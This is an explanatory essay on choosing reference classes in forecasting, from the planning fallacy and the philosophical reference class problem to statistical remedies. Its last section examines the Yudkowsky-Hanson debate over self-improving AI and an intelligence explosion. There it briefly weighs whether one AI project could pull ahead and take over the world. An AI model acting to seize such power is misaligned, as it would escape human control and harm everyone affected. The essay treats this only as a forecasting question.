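# Motivated choice of reference classes in forecasting technological change

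## What a reference class is and why forecasters use one

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one and whose outcomes the forecaster uses to predict it. Forecasting with reference classes goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in the 1970s studied the errors people make when they predict by intuition. Planners of large public projects and people who try to forecast technology have since adopted the method.

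Suppose a family wants to know how long its new kitchen will take. It could add up the time for each step, such as a few days to strip out the old units, a week for pipes and wiring, and two weeks for cabinets and tiles. This is the inside view, a forecast made by reasoning about the details and mechanisms of the case itself. The family could also ask the neighbours. If twenty households on the street have redone their kitchens in recent years, those twenty jobs can serve as a reference class. If fifteen of them took more than two months, the base rate of doing so (the frequency of that outcome within the class) is 75%. A forecast based only on such figures, ignoring the details of this family's project, takes the outside view. People also use the two terms more loosely, for instance to contrast a person's own reasoning with a view that allows for other people's disagreement, and EA Forum's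 *Inside vs. outside view* records proposals to drop them for that reason.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report published as an article in 1979, used simple probability to explain why the cruder method can be more accurate. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses each one. But if there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen. The neighbours' completion times already include the delays from whatever went wrong, even problems nobody would have thought to list.

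### The curriculum committee

The best-known illustration comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), and the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces it at length. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone at a meeting to write down how many months the team needed to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

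He then asked a colleague, an expert in curriculum development, to recall other teams that had tried to develop a curriculum where none existed, and to say how long they had needed from the same stage. The expert answered that about 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He could not name any advantage the present team had over the others, and he thought it slightly below average in resources and potential.

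Nobody disputed that these figures were relevant, but the team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished some eight years later. *The outside view* notes that the expert had made an estimate much like everyone else's only moments before he gave the figures. He already knew about the other teams but didn't use that knowledge until a question prompted him to.

The story is weak evidence. It compares one project with one man's memory of an unstated number of others, and Kahneman conceded in an extract in McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey did not meet scientific standards.

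### From a class to a forecast

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduced the method to three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past, similar projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes (the spread as well as the average), and then places the present case in that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky's original had five steps because it split the last step into three. Their forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, assesses how reliable such estimates are, and corrects the estimate accordingly.

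Take the kitchen again, with invented numbers. A planner has inspected the house and expects the job to take 8 weeks. The twenty earlier jobs on the street averaged 15. How far she should move depends on how well estimates like hers track results, which Kahneman and Tversky measure by ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes: 0 if the predictions carry no information, 1 if they are perfect. If she has no records from which to compute it, she can ask herself how often she would correctly say which of two jobs will take longer. A success rate of *p* gives the index 2*p* − 1, a crude stand-in for ρ. Say she would be right 70% of the time. The index is then 0.4, and:

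corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

= 15 + 0.4 × (8 − 15) = 12.2 weeks

The popular version of this method contains an error. The film example that Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003, which *The outside view* reprints, applies the coefficient backwards, so a more reliable forecaster's estimate is moved closer to the average. With an intuitive estimate of $95 million in ticket sales, a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6, their arithmetic gives $62 million, while the 1977 formula gives $73 million.

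The corrected estimate can be rewritten as ρ × own estimate + (1 − ρ) × class average, which shows how much the choice of class matters. Suppose the planner notices that the family also wants a wall moved, and decides that whole-house renovations, which averaged 25 weeks, are a better comparison. This class average is ten weeks higher than the first, so her corrected forecast rises by six weeks to 18.2, although the house and her own 8-week estimate are unchanged. The less reliable her own judgement is, the lower ρ is and the more the choice of class matters. At ρ = 0, the forecast equals the class average.

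The uncertainty of a forecast also depends on the class. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class. When ρ is 0.4, that factor is 0.92, so the planner's inspection of the house narrows the range by only 8%. Kahneman and Tversky report that many of their students found this hard to believe.

They offered the whole procedure as a suggestion for better practice, and said plainly that it had yet to undergo systematic evaluation.

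### Students' deadlines and Christmas shopping

Most of the early experiments concern the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's name for the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit them. Among the 33 who submitted before the researchers closed their records, the average best guess was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5 days. Their average estimate for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could was 48.6 days, about a week less than the actual time, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

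Students also underestimated how long smaller jobs, such as cleaning a flat or mending a bicycle, would take. They predicted 5.0 days on average and reported taking 9.2. In another study, students thought aloud while making their predictions, and 71% of their remarks were about their plans for the task, while 7% were about their past experience.

The fourth study comes closest to testing the outside view. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and asked when they would finish it. A control group, which only made a prediction, predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, typically about one day before. This barely helped, as they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group recalled the same history, worked out the date they would finish if they followed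 their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story in which that happened. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

The result is impressive, but the third group's predictions were no more accurate overall. Their errors were no longer skewed in one direction, yet they still missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the control group, counting errors in both directions. The third group also didn't simply copy their past record. Buehler and colleagues point out that doing so would have made their predictions far too pessimistic, because students finished this task well before their usual last-minute date. The study therefore supports using the outside view to correct bias, but not the stronger claim that forecasters should rely on past outcomes alone.

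*Planning Fallacy* reports, at second hand, a study of what happens when people add inside-view detail to a forecast. Researchers asked one group to make specific plans for their Christmas shopping, and this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only named a date, expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas. The essay also mentions Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished them one day before.

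Flyvbjerg describes another experiment in which new college students rated their own academic prospects. On average, they expected to do better than 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole intake. Other new students were first asked about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, which they already knew. Their ratings were 20% lower, though still too high.

These conditions suit the method because the student has handed in dozens of similar assignments and each result is known within weeks. Kahneman and Tversky had already noted that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true figure, the figure typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature miss about as often as their stated confidence implies, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. They thought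 there was little or no record of similar cases to consult for questions such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. By contrast, an article in McKinsey Quarterly advises executives that they can find a reference class even for ground-breaking innovations, whether it holds "five cases or 500".

### Choosing the class

Forecasters get very little guidance on the first step, although the second and third come with instructions and even a formula. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said the right class for the curriculum was "pretty obvious", but he saw no single answer for a new film. The forecaster could look at the director's earlier films or at other films in the genre.

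Kahneman and Tversky had met the same difficulty in forecasting book sales. A publisher can compare a manuscript with other books by the author, other books on the topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class gives the best statistics but may be too mixed to be informative. A new book may also sell more or fewer copies than any of the author's few earlier books, even though those seem the natural comparison. Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards books on the same topic, but said only that this class "could be" the most appropriate.

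Lovallo and Kahneman, in the 2003 article, call the choice a matter of "both art and science" and ask for a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful yet narrow enough to be truly comparable. This describes a good choice but not how to make it. In their example, a manager at a chemical company is considering building an olefin plant (olefins are raw materials for plastics) with a new processing technology. Chemical plants of any kind that were the first to use a new process may be a better guide than the more obvious class, existing olefin plants, if newness affects the outcome more than the product does. Both classes consist of real plants with track records, and the manager has to decide before the new plant is built which similarity matters more.

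Changing the units of comparison sometimes makes dissimilar projects comparable. Kahneman and Tversky observe that development projects in different technologies seem too different to compare by total cost, but can be compared by the percentage each went over budget. Someone still has to decide that overruns are what to compare. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no general rule for choosing among them.

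When the choice of reference class is open, it leaves room for motivated cognition, in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects which evidence a person seeks, accepts or gives weight to. Kahneman and Tversky thought wishes played only a secondary part in the planning fallacy, because people underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it. Buehler and colleagues gave wishes a larger part, suggesting that people are most inclined to dismiss their own record when they dislike what it implies. They found that students who finished late explained their timing by more temporary and more specific causes than students who finished on time did. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past and erred towards pessimism. Motivation could explain this, since observers have less reason to dismiss the record, but so could ignorance,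 since observers know too little about the other person's week to build a hopeful plan.

A student who explains away a bad record finds out within days whether that was a mistake, but someone forecasting a new technology may wait decades for a result and has several defensible reference classes to choose from. How often do these forecasters choose, knowingly or not, the class whose forecast they already preferred, and which safeguards make this harder?

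## Why no general rule picks the right reference class

A forecast from a reference class has this form: a proportion *p* of the cases in class F had outcome G, and the present case is an F, so the probability that it will have outcome G is *p*. But the same case also belongs to classes F₂ and F₃, each with a different proportion of cases that had outcome G. All three arguments have true premises and the same form, but their conclusions contradict one another, so at most one can be right, and we can't tell which from their form.

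The English logician John Venn wrote in 1876 that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He considered whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of Englishmen of fifty and the class of people with consumption, which have different survival rates.

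Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, also proposed the best-known rule for dealing with it. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, quotes Reichenbach's advice to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For John Smith, that class is fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if enough of them are on record.

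The preference for narrow classes is sensible because a narrower class uses more of what the forecaster knows about the case. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, proved that, among principled policies, this one gives the most accurate probabilities attainable. The proof holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any way of scoring forecasts under which people do best by stating the probability they believe. However, it assumes that the forecaster knows the exact frequency in each class, which someone with a handful of past cases can only estimate.

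### Narrowness against precision

Suppose we want to forecast whether a new energy technology will be commercial within 20 years. The figures below are invented, and each class is a subset of the one above it.

| Reference class | Commercial within 20 years | Estimated rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy technologies that reached a working prototype | 60 of 200 | 30% | about 3 points |
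| Those made in factories as small, repeated units | 7 of 12 | 58% | about 14 points |
| Those that also rely on the same physical effect | 0 of 3 | 20% (Laplace's rule) | see below |

The standard error measures how far an observed proportion typically differs from the underlying rate by chance. For a proportion *p* among *n* cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many cases. With no successes in three attempts, the formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. If the underlying rate were 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

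Laplace's rule of succession avoids this absurdity. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it puts the probability of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/5. The rule follows from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. Its estimate equals the observed success rate after adding one success and one failure to the record.

Those two imaginary cases barely change the estimate from the class of 200, moving it from 30.0% to 30.2%, but they greatly affect the estimate from the class of three. Another common version of the rule adds half a success and half a failure instead, which gives 12.5% for the class of three. Much of the estimate from the narrowest class therefore comes from an assumption the forecaster made before looking at any technology.

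Reichenbach's rule needs a threshold for "reliable", and he gave no general one. A forecaster who insists on a standard error below 5 points must use the broad class and forecast 30%. One who tolerates 15 points can use the middle class of twelve cases and forecast 58%, and one who accepts a class of three cases forecasts 20%. Because the estimate rises and then falls as the class narrows, someone who hopes the technology will succeed can defend stopping at the middle class, which gives the highest estimate.

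Thorn suggests that in such cases, precise figures for a broad class can often supply an estimate for a narrower class within it. This gives the three technologies a rate based on plenty of data, but it assumes they are typical of the broad class. Anyone who proposed the narrow class did so because they thought its members were not typical.

### When neither class contains the other

Reichenbach's rule also requires one class to be narrower than the other, and often neither is. In an old example that Franklin repeats, Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem "unsolved". He thinks that when the estimates conflict so badly, the parties may be reduced to arguing about whether Texas or philosophy has more to do with wealth.

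Reichenbach held that nobody should draw a conclusion in this situation until they have collected data on the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, disagrees. He imagines pairing every member of the first class with every member of the second, and keeping only the pairs in which both members have the outcome or both lack it. If the rates in the two classes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of the remaining pairs that have the outcome is:

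*r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂))

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. If 60% of residents in south-facing flats own a car and 40% of third-floor residents do, the formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning one. That seems fair, since one figure is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

The formula is less convincing when both rates are low. If each class has a rate of 30%, it gives about 16%. But if 30% is also the rate for the whole building, then living on the third floor or facing south is unrelated to car ownership, and there is no obvious reason to go below 30%. The formula uses only the two class rates, so it gives the same answer whatever the building's overall rate is.

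Data on how reference classes overlap would be better than any formula for choosing between them, as a puzzle in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. The puzzle is whether Alfred, the only Canadian scout, paid. Roth and Tolbert use the case to show three classes giving three different answers, but the totals settle it. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, one too many, so Alfred must have paid and been counted in both groups. Totals rarely settle such a question, and a forecaster comparing technologies usually has no count of the overlap.

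The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using only homogeneous classes, meaning those in which no further subdivision would change the rate. A forecaster who had such a class would have no reason to look for a narrower one. Roth and Tolbert point out that the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite amount of data is enough to find a homogeneous class or even to confirm that one has been found.

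### Changing the meaning of probability

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if we don't equate probability with frequency, because versions of each of the main alternative interpretations have a reference class problem of their own. This is relevant to the many forecasters who treat a probability as a degree of belief, even though a belief about one technology doesn't obviously need a class of similar ones.

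The classical interpretation defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs. But a technology's success has a probability of a half if the cases are success and failure, and perhaps a third if they are wide use, niche use and abandonment. The logical interpretation defines probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so the answer varies with which evidence is included and how it is described. The propensity interpretation defines probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Someone has to specify the set-up, which could be a reactor design, or that design built by a particular firm under particular regulations.

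Subjectivists treat probability as degree of belief. Some of them require a reasonable person's beliefs to follow known frequencies, so they have to say which frequencies. In practice, this often comes up as the choice of a prior, the probability a forecaster starts from before considering the details of the case. Other subjectivists require only coherence, which means that a person's probabilities must not conflict with one another. They avoid the problem, but their view allows one coherent person to give the energy technology a 2% chance and another to give it 90% without either making a mistake.

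Hájek calls the interpretations that escape in this way "no-theory" theories of probability. He objects that they do not explain clearly why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. An investor who asks for the chance of success wants to know how much confidence the evidence warrants, and coherence alone cannot determine that.

Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as relative to a condition. A technology can then have a 30% chance given that it is an energy technology and a 58% chance given that it is made in factories, without contradiction. But the investor still has to decide which condition to act on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

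### A statistical test for rival classes

Courts have to choose between reference classes even though philosophers have not agreed on how, and the parties proposing them want to win. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. A low background risk helps her case, so she proposes women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. Using every fact about her would leave her as the only member of the class, with no statistics for estimating her background risk.

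A jury's sense of what is reasonable gives little help in choosing a reference class, because each side offers a plausible class that favours its own case. Cheng notes that lawyers never propose an absurd class, such as sushi-loving women with blue handbags and red cars, because they know a jury would reject it.

Cheng proposes treating the choice as a problem of model selection, the branch of statistics concerned with how complicated a model should be. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the relationship, while a very wiggly curve can pass close to every point and still predict new students' grades badly because it fits accidents in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Cheng compares an overly narrow reference class to the wiggly curve and an overly broad one to a line that is too simple. Statisticians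 have formulas that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use one to compare the two sides' reference classes.

The best known is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model on how well it fits the record and subtracts 2 for each quantity the model has to estimate. The measure of fit is twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the outcomes that occurred. For each estimated quantity, the closely related Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of cases, which is 5.3 for 200 cases.

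In the invented energy example, giving the twelve factory-made technologies their own success rate improves the fit by 4.4. This is more than AIC's penalty for the extra rate but less than BIC's, so AIC selects the narrower class, with a forecast of 58%, and BIC selects the broad class, with a forecast of 30%. Giving the three technologies in the narrowest class a separate rate as well improves the fit by another 6.8, and both criteria then select the three-way split. None of those three succeeded, so their best-fitting rate is zero and the forecast becomes 0%. Both criteria rely on large-sample approximations, and three cases are far too few for these to hold.

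Franklin, replying to Cheng's full essay, accepts the approach as workable but thinks it has equally credible rivals. He prefers to first find out which features of a case matter. His method needs a database with a row for each case and a column for each feature. In the simplest version, a feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, and the ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features. The database might hold hundreds of sales for house prices, or millions of records for genetic or financial data. Algorithms that select comparison firms for valuing a company also have plenty of data. But with only twelve technologies and dozens of possible features, some features will match the pattern of successes by chance.

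Background knowledge can rule out some of the features that might define a reference class. Franklin discusses Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips through a New York airport. The estimate was based on the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi worked as a bridge toll collector, but it was reasonable to assume that his job had no bearing on how much he carried. Franklin says that a committee of experts or cross-examination must test such claims, because a statistical formula cannot check them. For a new technology, the experts may disagree about which features matter.

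The formulas also offer little protection against a forecaster who looks at the outcomes before choosing the classes. According to *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection*, the correction for overfitting fails when people design models after seeing the data, or when they consider too many models without a positive reason for including each one. If the underlying success rate for the twelve factory-made technologies were 30%, seven or more would succeed only about 4% of the time, so their seven successes look like good evidence that they are different. But someone who searched through ten unrelated groups of twelve would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one that did as well by luck.

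Cheng limits his claim to the courtroom. He says that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, but that a court only has to decide which side's proposal is better. A forecaster working alone has no opponent to propose a rival class, and can leave out any class whose forecast is unwelcome.

### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes more manageable for someone making thousands of predictions. A hospital might have two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within 12 weeks. Both models match the overall readmission rate and the rates for every age group and diagnosis the hospital has checked. They can still disagree sharply about individual patients, just as two reference classes can.

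Their solution is to treat the patients the models disagree about as a new reference class. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the first model gives a higher risk than the second for 1,000 patients, with averages of 40% and 20%. The hospital finds that 33% of patients like these came back. Because the averages are 20 points apart, the true rate had to be at least 10 points away from one of them. Here the second model is 13 points too low. Raising its forecasts for this group by 13 points makes it more accurate overall by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0).

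The hospital then looks for another large group on which the models disagree and repeats the correction. Each round lowers a Brier score by at least a minimum amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the process has to stop. By then the two models give nearly the same forecast for nearly every patient. For example, a rough calculation that ignores constant factors suggests that bringing the models within 5 points of each other for 95% of patients takes up to 800 rounds and about 34,000 records.

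This is an advance for hospitals and insurers, because two models that are equally consistent with the data can no longer lead to very different decisions about large numbers of people. It helps any one patient much less, because the models may still disagree about a small share of patients, and that patient may be among them. Even where the models agree, the hospital has checked only average rates for groups, and Roth and Tolbert say clearly that the individual reference class problem remains.

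These remedies therefore do not work for a one-off question about a new technology. The energy forecaster has at best 200 past cases, only three of which closely resemble the new one. The 200 come from different decades, with different markets and engineering, so they may be a poor sample of what is possible now. If one person forecasts a 30% chance of success and another 58%, they disagree about a single technology and have no group of 1,000 to look up. They may have to wait 20 years for the outcome, which will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Success would be only about twice as likely under the higher forecast as under the lower one, and failure would favour the lower forecast by even less.

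## Why unprecedented technologies attract rival reference classes

The invented energy technology had 200 predecessors to count, but some technologies have hardly any. Questions about these are hard for four reasons. With few past cases, any base rate is imprecise. Those cases all differ greatly from the new one, so no narrow class contains both. Different causes may be at work this time, in which case even a precise base rate may not apply. The outcome also comes late, and if it is decades away, forecasters can't learn from their mistakes.

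The choice of reference class hardly matters in practice for a bear, unlike for an unprecedented technology, because people have met bears before and anyone can look up what happened. In the comments on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), a post by a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagined meeting a bear and wondering whether it was dangerous, given that most land mammals are not but most predators are. The author replied that most predators are tiny insects, which makes predators an even safer class than land mammals, and that animals bigger than oneself tend to be quite dangerous.

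The best-documented dispute over rival reference classes concerns machines that improve their own intelligence, for which there was no such record. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this "intelligence explosion" as a question about returns on investment, namely how much more intelligence a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. Many people call the event the singularity, although some use that word for any sudden jump in economic growth.

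Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in a long series of blog posts in 2008. Their book collects the posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and Yudkowsky's 2013 report.

The name "reference class tennis" seems to come from a comment Yudkowsky left under taw's post in November 2009. He remarked on how many disputes end with each side answering the other's reference class with a different one. He thought this happened because beliefs rest partly on intuitions that people can't inspect. When they try to share an intuition, they point to cases that look similar, or to the examples they learned the pattern from.

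### Draws from the same barrel

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky explained when he would trust the outside view. He imagines a student who planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She plans to finish the next one 8 days early. A forecaster with this history and many similar ones can predict 1 day without analysing her case further, even if she protests that this time is different.

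He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He wants many past draws, similar forces at work in each, and a new case at least as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. One commenter compared the problem to face recognition software. A new photograph that falls in the middle of a large cluster of pictures of Jack is probably of Jack, but if it is equally close to pictures of Susan, Laura and Katherine, the sensible response is to collect more data.

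The similarity condition is weak on its own. A class whose members have almost nothing in common meets it easily, because a new case can hardly differ more from them than they do from each other. The condition also requires a way of measuring similarity, and people who disagree about the class are likely to disagree about that too. The requirement of similar forces therefore has to rule out most of the unsuitable classes. But a forecaster can't tell whether the forces are similar without some idea of what they are, so deciding whether to trust the outside view takes some inside-view reasoning.

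A commenter objected that the evidence for simple methods extends well beyond homework and shopping. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting political and foreign affairs, where large and shifting forces affect outcomes. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Tetlock's book, replied that he wasn't surprised the experts did badly, but he would be suspicious of any model built after the events it supposedly predicted.

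### Four classes for one event

At least four reference classes have been proposed for self-improving machines, and their forecasts have little in common.

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to a faster mode of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The economy starts doubling every few weeks or months |
| Moore's law | Successive generations of computer chips | Computing power keeps doubling at its usual pace |
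| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Prophecies and predictions of a transformed world | Nothing of the kind happens |
| New processes for producing complex designs | The origin of life, the origin of human design | A break so large that earlier trends are a poor guide |

One commenter under taw's post advised intersecting the rival classes to get a smaller and more relevant one, but no past case belongs to all four classes.

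#### Growth transitions

Hanson proposed the growth transitions in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He argued that growth is steady over the very long run, except for rare, sudden switches to a much faster rate. The dates and doubling times below are his, as listed in Yudkowsky's 2010 post. The last column shows the previous doubling time divided by the current one.

| Era | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
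|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, later about 15 | 15 times at first, later 57 |

*How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes a magazine article in which Hanson says the economy's growth rate jumped by between 60 and 250 times. Another jump of that size from a doubling time of 15 years would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's forecasts varied. *Outside View of Singularity* puts the next doubling time at a week to a month, Yudkowsky's 2010 post attributes to him a forecast of one to two weeks, and the 2013 report cites a 1998 paper in which he predicted a month to a year. The longest of these is about fifty times the shortest, although they all come from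 one person using much the same history.

The history is open to question. The first row shows growth in brain size, the second in population and the last in economic output, so the speed-ups compare growth in different things. The industrial jump was 57 times, just short of Hanson's range, even if we use the later doubling time. If we use the rate at the start of the era, it was about 15 times, and another jump of that size would make the economy double once a year.

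This class contains only transitions that happened, so it can't directly give the probability of another one. Hanson relied on timing instead, and thought another transition was perhaps overdue. The number of doublings in each era suggests why. On his figures, brains doubled about 16 times before humans appeared, hunters about 9 times before farming, and farmers between 7 and 8 times before industry. By 2008 industry had doubled between 5 and 19 times, depending on how quickly the doubling time fell from 58 years to 15. Three completed eras are very little evidence, but the comparison gives a rough date.

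Hanson also concluded that no single project would take over the world. He argued that early adopters had gained less from each transition than from the one before, partly because information had become easier to share and partly because competitors had come to depend more on one another. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. A commenter replied that people could copy farming and industrial methods by looking at them, while the owner of an AI system can keep its code on a private server.

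Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree more about where explosive growth would happen than about how fast it would be. As a reader of *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* pointed out, an economy that doubles every week or two is already explosive. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to happen inside one project, while Hanson expected it to happen across the whole economy. The table of doubling times has no bearing on which of them is right. Hanson's case depends on his account of the mechanisms that have shrunk the advantage of going first.

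#### Moore's law

According to Yudkowsky, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil saw Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, as the obvious reference class. Moore's law is a trend more than a set of finished cases, though each generation of chips can count as one case. When the two met in 2001, Yudkowsky asked about a chart that showed a $1,000 computer equalling one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on a single trend. Getting from one brain to a billion takes about 30 doublings, or 45 years at 18 months each. Yudkowsky wondered why the pace would stay the same once minds with a billion times as much computing power could work on the problem.

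Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky cautions that Kurzweil was answering off the cuff and may since have changed his view.

Of the four classes, this one has by far the best data. It also has the most regular past, though that depends on which curve is chosen. Yudkowsky notes that the similar trend in the speed of individual processors broke down in 2004, while transistor density was still on course when he wrote in 2013. The weakness is that human engineers designed every chip on the curve, sometimes with the help of software. The record doesn't cover the time being forecast, when humans no longer design the chips.

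#### Beliefs in a new world

The third class comes from another post by taw, which Yudkowsky was answering. Taw argued that belief in the singularity belongs with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and that none of these has ever come true.

The members of this class are beliefs, and the base rate is the share that turned out to be correct. If the only reason to expect a new world were that some people do, a long record of failed prophecies would be a good reason to ignore their expectation. But a record of beliefs provides no information about chips or software, so a causal argument is a separate reason that needs its own answer.

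The alleged 0% success rate also depends on which predictions count. Farming and industry each created a new world by any ordinary standard. To keep the rate at zero, taw has to hold either that nobody saw them coming or that those who did had the wrong sort of belief. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky mockingly renames the class as supposed big future events "that haven't been observed". That class has a success rate of zero by definition, because any prediction that comes true leaves it.

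Even if the record held no successes, Laplace's rule would give a 1% chance, not 0%, that the next prophecy comes true after 100 failures. If many of the prophecies copied one another and only ten were independent, the rule would give 8%.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2010 post suggested that a better reference class would be attempts to reason about matters where everyday experience provides no clear feedback. He noted that clever people had taken contradictory positions on the singularity, some with massive overconfidence, and counted himself and Yudkowsky among those who had said absurd things. This class is a reason to distrust confident forecasts on every side, including the forecast that nothing will happen.

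#### Life and human design

Yudkowsky's own reference class contained two events, the origin of life and the moment when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. It suggested that anyone who expects things to continue much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He offered it mainly to show how easy it is to pick a reference class that supports one's view.

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that the two events, the emergence of life and of human engineering, each caused a sudden jump in how quickly complex order appeared on Earth. He calculates that a mutation giving a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

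Two cases are too few to give a frequency, so this reference class is an analogy and provides no date or growth rate. Its membership is also disputable. A commenter argued that people have long used machines to extend their own intelligence, so machine design continues human design and is not a third kind. He added that anyone who divides history more finely should also count the origins of language, writing and the computer.

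Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people can tell which similarity matters only once they know the outcome, and this applies to all of these classes, including his own. If one AI project suddenly pulls ahead, people will say that the event resembled the origin of life and not the invention of farming. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the opposite. If nothing happens, they will compare it to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

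He thought that when everyone finds a different reference class obvious, they are probably extrapolating too far. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign but an unreliable test, since anyone who dislikes a base rate can propose a rival class, as opposing lawyers do. It is better evidence of this problem when the people who disagree have no stake in the answer.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, and defended this with an argument from economics. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could increase employment by accepting somewhat higher prices. But when the Federal Reserve, hoping to lower unemployment, stopped restraining inflation, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation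 and changed their behaviour. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern seen under one policy may fail under another, because the policy helped produce it. To predict a new policy's effects, economists should model whatever stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology they have. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to a reference class whenever the new case changes the process that generated the old ones.

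Yudkowsky applies it to chips. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months when human researchers do the work. Now suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' worth of research in 9 months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 36 months

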